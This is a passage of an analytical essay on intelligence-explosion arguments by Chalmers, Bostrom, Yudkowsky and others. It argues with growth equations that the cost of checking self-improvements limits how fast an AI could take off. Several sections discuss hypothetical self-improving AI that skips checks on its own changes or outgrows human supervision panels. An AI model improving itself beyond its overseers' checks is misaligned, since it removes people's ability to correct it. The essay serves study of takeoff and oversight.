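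McDermott argued that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his induction stipulates a gain of at least δ every time. McDermott also doubted that hardware is reliably extendible because, as Awret summarises the point, breakthroughs in it are discontinuous and unpredictable. This objection is fairly close to one about checking, since if nobody can predict which design will be the breakthrough, somebody has to try several. But as Awret gives it, the objection concerns whether the next breakthrough will come, not how much work the trials would take.

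Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, complained that the argument proves "both too much and too little". If a singularity is likely, he reasoned, it has probably happened already, and we are simulated beings whose creators will destroy us before we become a threat. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably go unobserved, because superintelligent beings would run millions of them at once, leave them unattended, and collect the statistics later. In this picture, even superintelligent beings learn things by running many trials and waiting for the results, though neither Prinz nor Chalmers was discussing the cost of experiments.

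Hutter came nearest to the problem. If an agent speeds up and its environment does not, the agent has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of its own time. Its decisions become better reasoned but less informed, and Hutter suspects that there may be a limit to what it can do with so little information. He didn't discuss a machine testing its successor, but the same reasoning applies. A designer that thinks a thousand times faster than its tests produce results will spend most of its time without new data.

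Hutter also gives a reason to expect some checks to require few resources. In a virtual world, copying a program takes almost no resources, so experimenting on the copies would take few as well. That would help with any test run entirely inside a computer. But he notes that some things would be harder in a virtual world, such as discovering new physics, which a processor designer may sometimes need to do.

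In his reply, Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. This may be a little unfair to Aleksander, who, by Awret's account, had argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which would make the thesis false. Still, nobody seems to have asked which abilities make up the capacity to create a better system. A list of those abilities would probably have included checking.

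Chalmers argued that even if intelligence has limits close to ours, speed and numbers alone might produce something very near AI++. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being might do all the project's thinking in a second, but the project also included Fermi's pile, and the team would have had to wait for the reaction in it to grow however fast they thought.

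Chalmers also repeats a parody of Good's argument that a teacher gave him at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers invites readers to look for the flaws and ask whether the original argument shares them. He suggests that we may be unable to teach a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity may lead to diminishing returns. The explosion would also take a very long time, because nobody can tell how well a superteacher teaches teachers until the pupils have grown up and taught pupils of their own.

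## Bostrom's recalcitrance and what it includes

Chalmers needed an extra premise to say how soon each machine would create a better one. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the question of speed a chapter of its own. He asks how long it would take to get from a machine about as capable as an ordinary adult to one vastly more capable than all of humanity together, and he starts from an equation:

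Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort applied to making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour of work by a gifted engineer counts for more than an hour by a poor one. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that effort, or how much effort each unit of added intelligence takes. Bostrom calls the equation qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its terms, but he notes that anyone who knew the effort and the resulting rate of improvement could calculate the recalcitrance.

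Bostrom's recalcitrance is a catch-all for whatever slows improvement down. Suppose a team raises a system's intelligence by one unit a year and would raise it by ten if its changes never needed testing. Testing then accounts for nine-tenths of the recalcitrance. Failed changes and the repair of lost abilities also add to it, so the equation can account for all the slowing that checking causes. It is less clear that Bostrom included this slowing when he judged that recalcitrance could be low.

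Bostrom expects recalcitrance to vary. The easiest improvements usually come first, which leaves harder ones for later, but some improvements make others easier. His example is a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the end is quick again because few places are left. Checking a piece in a jigsaw also takes almost no effort, since you can see whether it fits, and a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds.

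### The crossover and two growth curves

Bostrom divides optimization power into contributions from the system itself, the project's staff, and the rest of the world (through better chips, for instance). The crossover is the point where the system starts to contribute more than the other two combined. Optimization power grows before the crossover because a promising project attracts researchers and money, and afterward because every gain in the system's ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

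To reach the crossover, the system has to lead "across all significant dimensions of improvement", though Bostrom adds in a note that it may overtake outside researchers one development task at a time. If testing is one of those dimensions, a system that produced brilliant designs but left the testing to people would not yet have reached the crossover.

In a box on the mathematics, Bostrom works through two cases. The simpler one has a constant recalcitrance k. All the optimization power comes from the AI, which applies all its intelligence I to improving itself, so optimization power equals I:

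dI/dt = I / k, which gives I = A·e^(t/k)

Intelligence then grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69k units of time. Setting optimization power equal to I assumes that a machine twice as intelligent does twice as much useful design work. This is a strong assumption, close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

In the other case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Outside effort stays at a constant level c and doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. Bostrom considers this roughly the historical pace of Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power per dollar) combined with advances in software. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance is 1/I, which means that each doubling takes the same total effort as the last. When the AI's own contribution has grown to equal c, it joins in:

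dI/dt = (c + I)·I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, the system grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and at 18 months the formula gives infinite intelligence. Bostrom says that physical limits would intervene before then. (He writes that recalcitrance would at that point cease to be constant, which must be a slip, since it has been falling all along on this curve.)

The arithmetic is right. Bostrom takes his starting rate from real engineering, so it already includes the time engineers spent testing their work and discarding what failed. But the formula then shortens everything in those 18 months, including the testing, by the same factor. By the tenth doubling after the crossover, the system does the same amount of work in about 18 hours. If making and testing trial versions took three of the original months, about three hours remain for it.

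Bostrom offers both cases as illustrations and claims only that the feedback after the crossover tends to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. Elsewhere in the chapter he goes further, writing that the doubling time might be "mere seconds in some scenarios" if growth came from better algorithms, or from content or hardware that already existed. He says growth that required physical construction, such as new factories, would take longer. But testing a better algorithm can also take time, and a doubling time of seconds is too short for even an hour of training.

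### Where low recalcitrance would come from

For AI, Bostrom looks for low recalcitrance in hardware, content and algorithms, which need very different amounts of checking.

Hardware improvements need the least checking, because a copy of a working program will also work. A program of human-level intelligence could run as more copies on more computers, or run faster on better ones. Bostrom estimates that a system that started on a personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, and that customized chips might add one or two orders of magnitude. He calls it a "hardware overhang" when enough computing power to run vast numbers of fast copies already exists by the time the software arrives. Somebody would still have to find out how to make a thousand copies cooperate, but a bad way of organizing them is fairly easy to undo.

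Bostrom uses "content" to mean what a system knows, as opposed to how it thinks. He imagines a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He comes close to discussing lost abilities when he remarks that reading a library is pointless for a mind that forgets the early entries before it gets to the later ones. He thinks emulated brains might need changes to their architecture to avoid this, but he expects an AI to have enough memory. However, a learning system with plenty of memory can still get worse at an old skill while it acquires new ones, and someone has to test the old skills to find out.

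Bostrom is much less sure about algorithms. He thinks it is difficult to predict how hard it will be to improve the algorithms of the first human-level AI, though he describes circumstances in which it would be easy. If one missing insight had held the field back, an AI might leap from below human level to far above it as soon as the insight came. In an earlier chapter he writes that attempts to build a general AI might fail almost completely until the last component is in place. So the failed attempts he expects come before the takeoff, when people are making them, but he gives no reason to think that later insights would come without failures.

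Another of Bostrom's examples is an AI that has a set of specialized techniques and a general reasoning ability, and uses whichever gives the better solution. While general reasoning is the weaker of the two, improving it does nothing for overall performance. Once it overtakes the specialized techniques, overall performance suddenly starts to rise as fast as the reasoning does, with no extra effort. Bostrom describes this as recalcitrance plummeting. But a system that kept only the changes that raised its overall score would discard all the early improvements to its reasoning, because none of them would raise that score. Its designers would need a separate test of general reasoning, and enough trust in that test to keep going until overall performance began to rise.

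Bostrom also quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that people will overlook progress below human level because everything in that range looks equally stupid to them. If so, they would overestimate recalcitrance and be poor judges of which changes to an early system were working.

Bostrom says almost nothing about testing, failed changes or lost abilities when he describes the AI path, but in the same chapter he includes all of them, or something very like them, when he describes other paths. With brain emulation, recalcitrance rises again after researchers have tested the most promising variations, and laws against certain experiments on digital minds could raise it further. Organizations need continual reform just to avoid getting worse. Genetic enhancement is unlikely to produce a fast or even a moderate takeoff, because the enhanced children have to grow up first.

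The delay in genetic enhancement is the most relevant, since a new AI may also need time to learn, as in Good's comparison with teaching a child. Even a few months of learning in every generation would rule out a fast takeoff. Bostrom points out that digital minds could skip much of their education by swapping files of memories and skills. He adds that this requires a standard format, so it would work best between similar minds and might not help a successor with a new architecture.

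Like Chalmers, Bostrom expects experiments on emulations to be easy. Programmers could add neurons to some area of the cortex and see how performance changed. But in a note in the previous chapter, he asks how long a human-like mind could keep working before it went mad or fell into a rut, and a short test would not answer that.

### From trial and error to understanding

Bostrom comes closest to saying how checking would change during a takeoff when he describes a seed AI, a program that can improve its own architecture. At first it might improve mainly by trial and error, by acquiring information, or with its programmers' help. Later it should understand its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms. This implies that checking would take less work, because a designer who knows why a change works needs fewer trials, as Good had said about theory. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion,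 and he does not estimate how large the reduction would be or how soon it would come.

Bostrom knew how much computation trial and error can take. When he asks what it would take to evolve human-level intelligence on a computer, he notes that evaluating the variants is typically the most computationally demanding part of an evolutionary algorithm. To evaluate intelligence, the computer would plausibly have to simulate how each creature's brain develops, learns and thinks. Bostrom assumes 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution and gives the computer one year to simulate them. It would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, whereas the fastest supercomputer of September 2013 managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. Nearly all of this computation would go to checking, since copying and mutating the creatures takes very little. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Bostrom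 cannot say whether they would save five orders of magnitude, ten or twenty-five.

Like Good, Bostrom counts the cost of experiments before the first machine but not after it. This might be justified if a seed AI understood enough to predict the effects of its changes. But it would best understand the system it already is, which helps more with small modifications than with a new architecture whose abilities depend on what it learns. In a later chapter, Bostrom suggests that an AI built for engineering might need wide-ranging abilities to predict how a design behaves in use and to deal with unexpected bugs.

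Bostrom also says a seed AI's essential qualities are that it is easy to improve and good at improving intelligence. A seed AI therefore has low recalcitrance by description, much as Chalmers's extendible methods were easy to extend by definition. But the claim that the first human-level AI will be a seed AI needs support.

### Difficulty, effort or delay

Counting checking as recalcitrance treats it as a property of the system being improved. One could instead deduct it from optimization power, which Bostrom defines as design effort, because someone who is testing a system is not designing one. As long as people do the checking, both methods give the same rate of improvement. If checking is four-fifths of a project's work, for example, dividing optimization power by five has the same effect as multiplying recalcitrance by five.

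Whether checking counts as a deduction from effort or as part of recalcitrance starts to matter once the AI checks its own upgrades. If it is a deduction from effort, checking speeds up as the AI improves, since a machine ten times as capable can do ten times as much designing and ten times as much testing. If checking still takes four-fifths of the effort, growth remains exponential, but the doubling time is five times as long as it would be without checking. If checking is part of recalcitrance, the effort it takes depends on the successor. A more intelligent successor may take more effort to examine because it has more abilities to lose and more ways to pass a test for the wrong reason. If that effort rose in proportion to intelligence, it would offset the growth in optimization power, and growth would no longer be exponential. Either method can reproduce the other's result if the share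 of checking or the recalcitrance is allowed to vary, but the first makes it natural to assume that checking keeps up with the AI's ability, which the second makes it natural to question.

Bostrom considered both kinds of cost when he wrote about the goal check, eight chapters after the equation. He imagines giving each new enhancement to a few emulated people at a time while a panel of their unenhanced colleagues studies whether it has corrupted their motives. The panel can validate its tests only on minds within the existing range of ability but has to apply them to minds outside it. Bostrom writes that small steps and long trials would help but would also raise the cost and slow progress. Any test of competence has the same validation problem, but the chapter on speed does not mention it.

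Bostrom also imagines permanent supervision, with one police agent for every two workers, one special-police agent for every two police agents, and so on upwards. There are about as many supervisors as workers in total, so about half the population does the checking. He considers this overhead significant but not necessarily prohibitive, which seems fair, because halving the effort doesn't stop exponential growth.

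A delay doesn't fit well into either optimization power or recalcitrance. The equation implies that ten times the optimization power produces ten times the rate of improvement, but ten times as many researchers cannot make a three-month training run finish sooner. If that wait takes up nearly all of each generation, hiring ten times as many researchers would raise recalcitrance almost tenfold when it is calculated from effort and results, as Bostrom suggests, even though the system itself was the same. After the crossover, each gain in the AI's ability would raise both optimization power and measured recalcitrance, so the rate would hardly change unless cleverer designers also made a larger improvement in each generation.

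### The case against falling recalcitrance

Katja Grace, who wrote *Superintelligence 6*, set out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and did not think it held. For three of the steps she gives neither a page of the book nor a derivation:

- Optimization power stays high relative to recalcitrance until the crossover.
- A high ratio before the crossover produces explosive growth, or else the crossover is close.
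- Recalcitrance does not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.

Grace found the claim about explosive growth or a nearby crossover the most controversial. The effort needed to check self-improvements casts more doubt on the assumption that recalcitrance stays low after the crossover, because the AI must by then examine successors cleverer than itself.

She uses Google to show how far off the crossover might be. If its search engine became 10% faster to use and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback is weak because searching is a small part of the work. It would also be weak for an AI that sped up design but not checking. If design were a fifth of the work, even an infinitely fast designer would complete each generation only 1.25 times as fast.

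Grace also looked for evidence that more money speeds up research. Public funding for renewable energy in OECD countries rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but she saw surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of progress, some of which changed at an almost constant rate. This is only one example, and she had not examined it closely, so it proves little. But it is what one would expect if research often has to wait for steps that more money can't speed up.

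Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that recalcitrance would fall when AI reached human level. They argued that a machine that reads with understanding has presumably been reading all along, and that a project that could gain a lot from cheap computers would already have bought them. One reply was that a machine might not be able to read at all until somebody found the right algorithm, though its writer conceded that the sudden change would then need explaining. Another was that a human-level machine could earn or steal computers, though the same writer admitted that this would help a few people in a basement more than a government project.

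This dispute affects how much checking is needed, because improvements in hardware and content need the least. If a project uses up those improvements before it reaches human level, later growth has to come mostly from better algorithms, which need the most checking.

Another commenter came close to identifying the cost of checking. They argued that people take 16 years to develop their full reasoning ability and perhaps 20 more to become a head hardware architect, so a newly designed AI would not be fully capable instantly either. The reply was that Bostrom's point does not depend on a timetable, since a machine that thought as well as a human and had a computer's other advantages would already be superhuman. This is a good answer for the first such machine, but not for its successors.

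*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity, I, in the equation. If intelligence consists of many distinct abilities, there may be no single quantity that grows at a rate proportional to itself. A reader replied that an AI could make progress on several quantities at once. It could, but it would then have to check several at once, and a single I would conceal this difficulty because a large gain in mathematics can outweigh a loss in planning.

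Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects to the treatment of recalcitrance itself. He claims that Bostrom never mentions the possibility that it might increase with intelligence. This is wrong, since Bostrom discusses diminishing returns, expects recalcitrance to rise again for emulations, and says that a fast takeoff could happen even if it were moderately increasing. But Bostrom's box has no worked case of rising recalcitrance, and Benthall supplies one. He lets optimization power and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence:

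dI/dt = (aI + b) / (pI + q)

As I becomes large, the rate approaches the constant a/p, so growth in intelligence becomes linear and there is no explosion. Bostrom's "moderately increasing" must therefore mean that recalcitrance rises less than proportionally to intelligence. Benthall suggests that recalcitrance might rise because good improvements become harder to find. It would also rise if they became harder to check.

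Benthall then argues that prediction, which any intelligent system needs, is hard for a system to improve by itself. He considers a system that uses Bayes's rule, the formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis from data. The system can calculate more accurately until its results are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently revise the probabilities it starts with, because anything it learns counts as data. It also cannot collect better data on its own, because collecting data requires interacting with the world.

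The limits on accuracy and speed barely weaken Bostrom's argument. He agrees that physical limits would end the growth, and recalcitrance can be infinite at a limit but very low for a long way before it. Benthall also allows that a system could experiment with new algorithms and keep those that do better on benchmark tests, but he doesn't account for the resources the tests would require. His point about data is stronger, because the results of testing a new design are data too, and they don't exist until somebody has built the design and run it. Bostrom could reply that the internet already contains an enormous amount of data, which a new machine could read in weeks, but that data wouldn't include the new design's test results.

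## What a checking cost does to the growth curve

Bostrom's equation has no separate term for checking, but adding one takes a little algebra. The calculation below is illustrative and uses made-up figures, and no author in the debate has proposed it as a model of a real takeoff. It helps to separate checking that only slows growth from checking that changes the shape of the growth curve.

Start from dI/dt = O/R, and suppose that the system does all the work of improving itself, so that O = cI, where c is the effort that each unit of intelligence supplies. If I measures how much useful design work the system does in an hour, this holds by definition. Recalcitrance is now the sum of two costs:

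R = r + v

Here r is the effort of designing and building one unit of added intelligence, and v is the validation cost of that unit, including failed attempts. The time the system takes to rise from I₀ to I is then

t = ∫ r/(cI) dI + ∫ v/(cI) dI

The first integral is the time spent designing and building, and the second is the time spent checking. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses a single integral for the total time, and finds that growth would reach infinity by a definite date if that integral stayed finite however large *I* became. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen, but a formula that eventually breaks down can still describe a long stretch of growth before then.

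The examples below assume that intelligence would at first double every year if checking took no effort, and that checking at first takes a tenth as much effort as designing and building.

### Checking that more effort can speed up

In the simpler of Bostrom's two cases, r is constant. If checking multiplies the recalcitrance by a constant m, then

dI/dt = cI/(mr), which gives I = I₀·e^(ct/mr)

Multiplying every cost by m makes the doubling time m times as long, but growth is still exponential. In the example, m is 1.1, so intelligence doubles about every thirteen months instead of every twelve. If failed attempts raised m to ten, a takeoff that would have taken a week would take ten weeks.

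*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reaches a similar result about people who supervise AI agents. In its model, verifying each decision in a task takes at least a fixed amount of effort. Better agents reduce that amount, but a task twice as long still takes about twice the effort. Liang grants that the amount could fall to zero for an agent that reliably checked itself, but adds that people would need considerable experience with the agent to know it was reliable.

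In Bostrom's faster case, designing gets easier as intelligence rises, so its cost is r/I. Without checking, dI/dt = cI²/r, and

I = I₀ / (1 − cI₀t/r)

This becomes infinite at t = r/(cI₀), which in the example is after about 17 months. Now suppose that each unit of improvement also needs a constant amount of checking, so that R = r/I + v. The time to reach I becomes

t = (r/c)(1/I₀ − 1/I) + (v/c)·ln(I/I₀)

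The first part, for designing, never exceeds 17 months. The second part, for checking, grows by the same amount with every doubling of intelligence and has no limit. Intelligence therefore never becomes infinite, and its growth approaches an exponential with rate c/v. In the example, checking adds about five weeks per doubling, so a thousandfold increase takes roughly 17 months of designing and 12 months of checking. Checking takes as much effort as designing by the time intelligence has grown tenfold, and 99% of the effort by the time it has grown a thousandfold.

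Even a small constant checking cost rules out infinite growth and doubling times of seconds. Growth can still be fast, though. A system that doubled its intelligence every five weeks would fit most people's idea of an explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include a similar sum in one of their models. If two necessary processes each use computing power and AI makes only one of them more efficient, overall efficiency approaches a limit set by the other process. They call the result a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Growth with a constant v doesn't stall, because a more intelligent system also puts more effort into checking. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with the level of capability, and an intelligence explosion as capability going to infinity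 in finite time. With a constant v, the growth rate keeps rising towards c/v, which meets their definition of self-sustaining acceleration but not of an intelligence explosion.

Checking may instead get harder as intelligence rises. Let r be constant again and let v = bI^β, with β positive. Then

t = (r/c)·ln(I/I₀) + (b/βc)(I^β − I₀^β)

While I is small, the logarithm dominates and growth looks exponential. Later the power of I dominates, and I grows in proportion to t^(1/β). If β is ½, intelligence eventually grows as the square of time, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If β is 1, growth becomes linear, as in Benthall's example of rising recalcitrance, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The slowdown is hard to predict from early growth. In the example with β = 1, the first doubling takes less than 14 months, hardly longer than with a constant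 checking cost.

If checking gets easier instead, it slows growth less and less. Suppose v = w/I, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half the effort to check each unit of improvement. The total time spent checking can then never exceed w/(cI₀), which is seven and a half weeks in the example. The system reaches each level of intelligence at most that much later than it would without checking, so if its intelligence would have reached infinity by some date without checking, it still does. But Ord's results imply that if v fell as slowly as 1/ln(I), growth would be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity by any date.

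All these cases assume that the system does its own checking. If only people may check, and they have H hours a year for it, intelligence can rise by at most H/v units a year. If v is constant, growth is at most linear, however brilliant the designer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole economy. It argues that the cost of automating work falls exponentially, but human time limits how cheaply anyone can verify the results, so verification becomes the main constraint on growth.

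### Checking that takes a fixed time

Extra effort does nothing for a check that consists mostly of waiting. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised for machines with many processors, gives the overall speed-up when a share P of the work goes N times faster and the rest doesn't speed up at all:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

Suppose a job takes 100 days, 20 of which are spent on checking. If everything else goes 10 times faster, the job takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. If everything else goes 100 times faster, it takes just under 21 days. The job can never take less than 20 days, so the speed-up can never be more than five-fold.

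*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a fixed split between the two kinds of work. A self-improving system might improve the split by replacing a slow test with a quick proof, but it might also make it worse. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on chip design, Wang (2026) warns that an AI agent can produce more candidates than the available tools and engineers can inspect. Candidates then arrive faster while accepted changes arrive more slowly, which Amdahl's law never predicts.

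In a series of self-improvements, the part that doesn't speed up sets a minimum length for each generation. Suppose every generation takes at least a calendar time T and multiplies intelligence by d. At most t/T generations fit into a time t, so

I ≤ I₀·e^(t·ln(d)/T)

If each generation multiplies intelligence by at most d and takes at least time T, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(d)/T. For example, if each generation adds 10%, as in Chalmers's series of 49 generations, and takes three months, intelligence grows by 46% a year and doubles in about 1.8 years.

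Fermi's uranium pile shows how much the length of a generation matters. By Yudkowsky's figures, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, so the number of neutrons took about 1,155 generations to double. This doubling took two minutes because a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. In a pile where prompt neutrons alone gave the same factor, the number would double every tenth of a second, so each generation would last less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

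Ord's analysis centres on generation time. He shows that any minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, however large the steps become, and he considers a minimum particularly likely. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades to develop and a better training procedure months, whereas an AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds. But he expects the quickest loops to run out of gains soon, because each improves only a small part of the system. He finds it plausible that growth would go from an exponential at human speed to a much faster one at machine speed, and later level off. Ord doesn't separate checking from the rest of the generation, so the minimum in his account could equally come from training or manufacture.

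The limit of ln(d)/T can rise, because d can rise. At a steady gain of 10% per generation, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes 73 generations, or just over 18 years. If the gains were 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on, it would take 14 generations, or three and a half years. A designer could raise d by testing many proposals at the same time and combining the successful ones. Ten successful changes of 10% each would multiply intelligence by 2.6 in a single generation, which is equivalent to doubling it in a little over two months. But changes that work separately can interfere with one another, so the combination needs its own check. The designer also needs enough equipment to run all the tests at once.

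Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a limit of the same form in a different model. An improvement in AI raises the productivity of research only after a delay τ, the time needed to reach a working successor. Meanwhile, further progress gets harder. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, R_AI, as the feedback from an improvement divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If R_AI is above 1, a small extra improvement grows over successive development cycles, but its growth rate cannot exceed ln(R_AI)/τ, however much research is under way. Checking lengthens τ. It also lowers R_AI if it rejects good changes, because Burtsev counts only the share of the potential gain that survives evaluation and integration into the next system.

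A fixed supply of computers can limit growth much as a fixed delay does. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model AI research as combining thinking and computing. Sceptics argue that thinking cannot replace much of the computing, because ideas eventually need testing in large experiments. If they are right, a million extra AI researchers add little once the computers are fully occupied. An explosion would then happen only if better algorithms made further improvements so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff could have produced one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If careful thought can replace experiments, the obstacle largely disappears. Whitfill and Wu's estimates support either view, depending on how they measure experiments.

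### Accepting changes unchecked

A system can avoid the validation cost altogether by keeping every change it makes. Suppose that good changes add 10% to its ability and bad ones remove 20%. Because successive changes multiply, the right average is that of their logarithms, which are 0.095 for a good change and −0.223 for a bad one. If a share p of the changes are good, the system gains nothing on average when

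0.095p = 0.223(1 − p)

If a good change multiplies a system's ability by 1.1 and a bad one multiplies it by 0.8, unchecked changes break even when about 70% of them are good. This is higher than the two-thirds that an ordinary average would give, because the changes compound. Two good changes and one bad one leave the system with 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.97 of its original ability. If only one change in ten is good, ten unchecked changes leave it with about 15%.

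Above the break-even rate, skipping the check can be sensible. If 90% of changes are good, the system gains about 6.6% per change without checking and 9% with perfect checking. Skipping the check then gives faster growth whenever a check takes more than about 35% as long as making the change. If 80% are good, skipping is faster only when a check takes more than about 1.4 times as long as the change. A very good designer can therefore avoid the delay from slow checks, and any estimate of how much checking slows growth should allow for this option.

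But the designer has to know that its success rate is above 70%, and the obvious evidence is a record of earlier checks. The rate can also fall if bad changes damage the system's design ability. A designer that starts at 75% might slip to 65%, after which it would lose ability on average with each further change, and its success rate would probably keep falling. Even if each change is very likely to succeed, some will probably fail over a long series. Liang calculates that 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, have only a 37% chance of all succeeding.

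A system that keeps an old copy of itself and restores it after every bad change loses time but no ability, so it will improve at any success rate above zero. To do this, it has to notice that it has become worse, and comparing the new version with the old one is a competence check. The old copy may have to make the comparison, since a change that damages the system's judgement may also stop it from noticing the damage.

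The system does not have to compare itself with its saved copy after every change. Suppose 70% of changes are good and it makes the comparison after every ten, keeping whichever version is better. It will keep the new version about 38% of the time and gain about 19% per ten changes on average. Checking each change separately would have gained it about 95%. In logarithms, a tenth of the checks preserves a little over a quarter of the growth, which is worthwhile if checks take much longer than changes.

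Software is the easiest to restore from a copy. Wang notes that engineers can often reverse changes to an FPGA too, because it is a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. They can't reverse a design change in a processor with fixed circuits once it has been made.

### How the cost changes as capability rises

When effort can speed up the checks, the growth curve depends mostly on β, the exponent that describes how checking effort per unit of improvement changes with intelligence. The table gives the time for a thousandfold increase in the running example, where checking always starts at a tenth of the effort of designing and building.

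| Checking effort per unit of improvement | Designing stays equally hard | Designing gets easier in proportion to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1.4 years |
| Falls in proportion to intelligence (β = −1) | 10.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Stays constant (β = 0) | 11 years | 2.4 years |
| Rises as the square root of intelligence (β = ½) | 19 years | 10 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence (β = 1) | 154 years | 146 years |

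In the first three rows, the time depends mainly on how hard it is to design improvements. In the last row, making design easier saves only eight years out of 154. In that case, Bostrom's question of whether better algorithms are easy to find would matter much less than whether they are easy to check.

A single advance in testing lowers the checking cost at every level without changing the exponent. In one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of that size, they can run a thousand times as many, but a fixed factor does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, the extrapolation would have to keep improving as the models grew. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they increase the effective computing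 power for research and for training the largest models by the same factor.

Wang identifies another influence on the exponent, which he calls revalidation locality: how much of the earlier evidence about a system a change makes obsolete. A one-line change to a chip design can affect the timing of much of the layout, while a much larger rewrite may leave a proven part intact. If an AI's improvements made little of the earlier evidence obsolete, the effort of checking might depend mostly on the size of the change, but if each new architecture made all the earlier tests obsolete, the effort would grow with everything the system could do.

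Early measurements of the exponent could be too low. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with research that is easy to check, such as making existing models run more efficiently, than with research that is hard to check, such as designing new architectures. If the improvements that are easy to check come first, the average cost of checking will rise as they run out.

The exponent β also depends on the scale used for intelligence. Ord's example is chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Measuring intelligence by the design work a system does in an hour settles the scale, at least in principle. One could then measure the effort of validating a 10% improvement, and measure it again once the system was twice as capable. If the effort was the same, β is −1 and checking will soon matter very little. If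 it had doubled, β is 0, and if it had quadrupled, β is 1.

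## Yudkowsky's case for FOOM: insight in place of trial and error

Yudkowsky did not estimate such an exponent in the 2008 debate, but his argument implies that it is negative. A designer that understands how minds work can go almost directly to a good design, so each improvement should take less checking as the designer's understanding grows.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from both sides. In the post that sets out his main claim, dated 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicts that FOOM will take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and that the AI could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He remarks that most people who object to this scenario object to its speed, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that a single AI could leave everyone else behind. The cost of checking self-improvements is relevant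 mainly to the speed.

### Cascades, cycles, insights and recursion

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls it a cascade when one development leads to another. For example, farming made trade repeatable, repeatable trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. A cycle is a very regular cascade in which the output of a process becomes its next input. His example is Fermi's uranium pile, where *k* is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so a change from 0.9994 to 1.0006 makes a great difference. For an AI, *k* would be the average number of further self-improvements each self-improvement sets off.

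An insight is a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve many different problems. Newton's calculus is the standard example. Yudkowsky also imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, until they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them. A person who understands addition doesn't need to acquire these abilities one at a time.

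Recursion happens when an AI works on its own ways of thinking. Suppose somebody asks an AI to find a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming job, except that the AI uses X for its own memories. If it finds a better algorithm, it can install it and start the next job with a better memory. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from humanity's progress so far, in which people improved their tools and knowledge but did not change the wiring of their brains.

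The difference between cascades and cycles matters more for checking than Yudkowsky indicates. His example of an economic cycle is a man who turns a potato and an hour's work into a potato clock, sells it for two potatoes, and starts again. The thousandth clock hardly needs testing, because the first 999 worked. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* points out that nobody can keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, so each round of self-improvement requires a new invention. Yudkowsky concludes that growth will be less smooth than in a uranium pile. It also follows that each new improvement is untested, however many came before it.

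### The keyhole between flatline and FOOM

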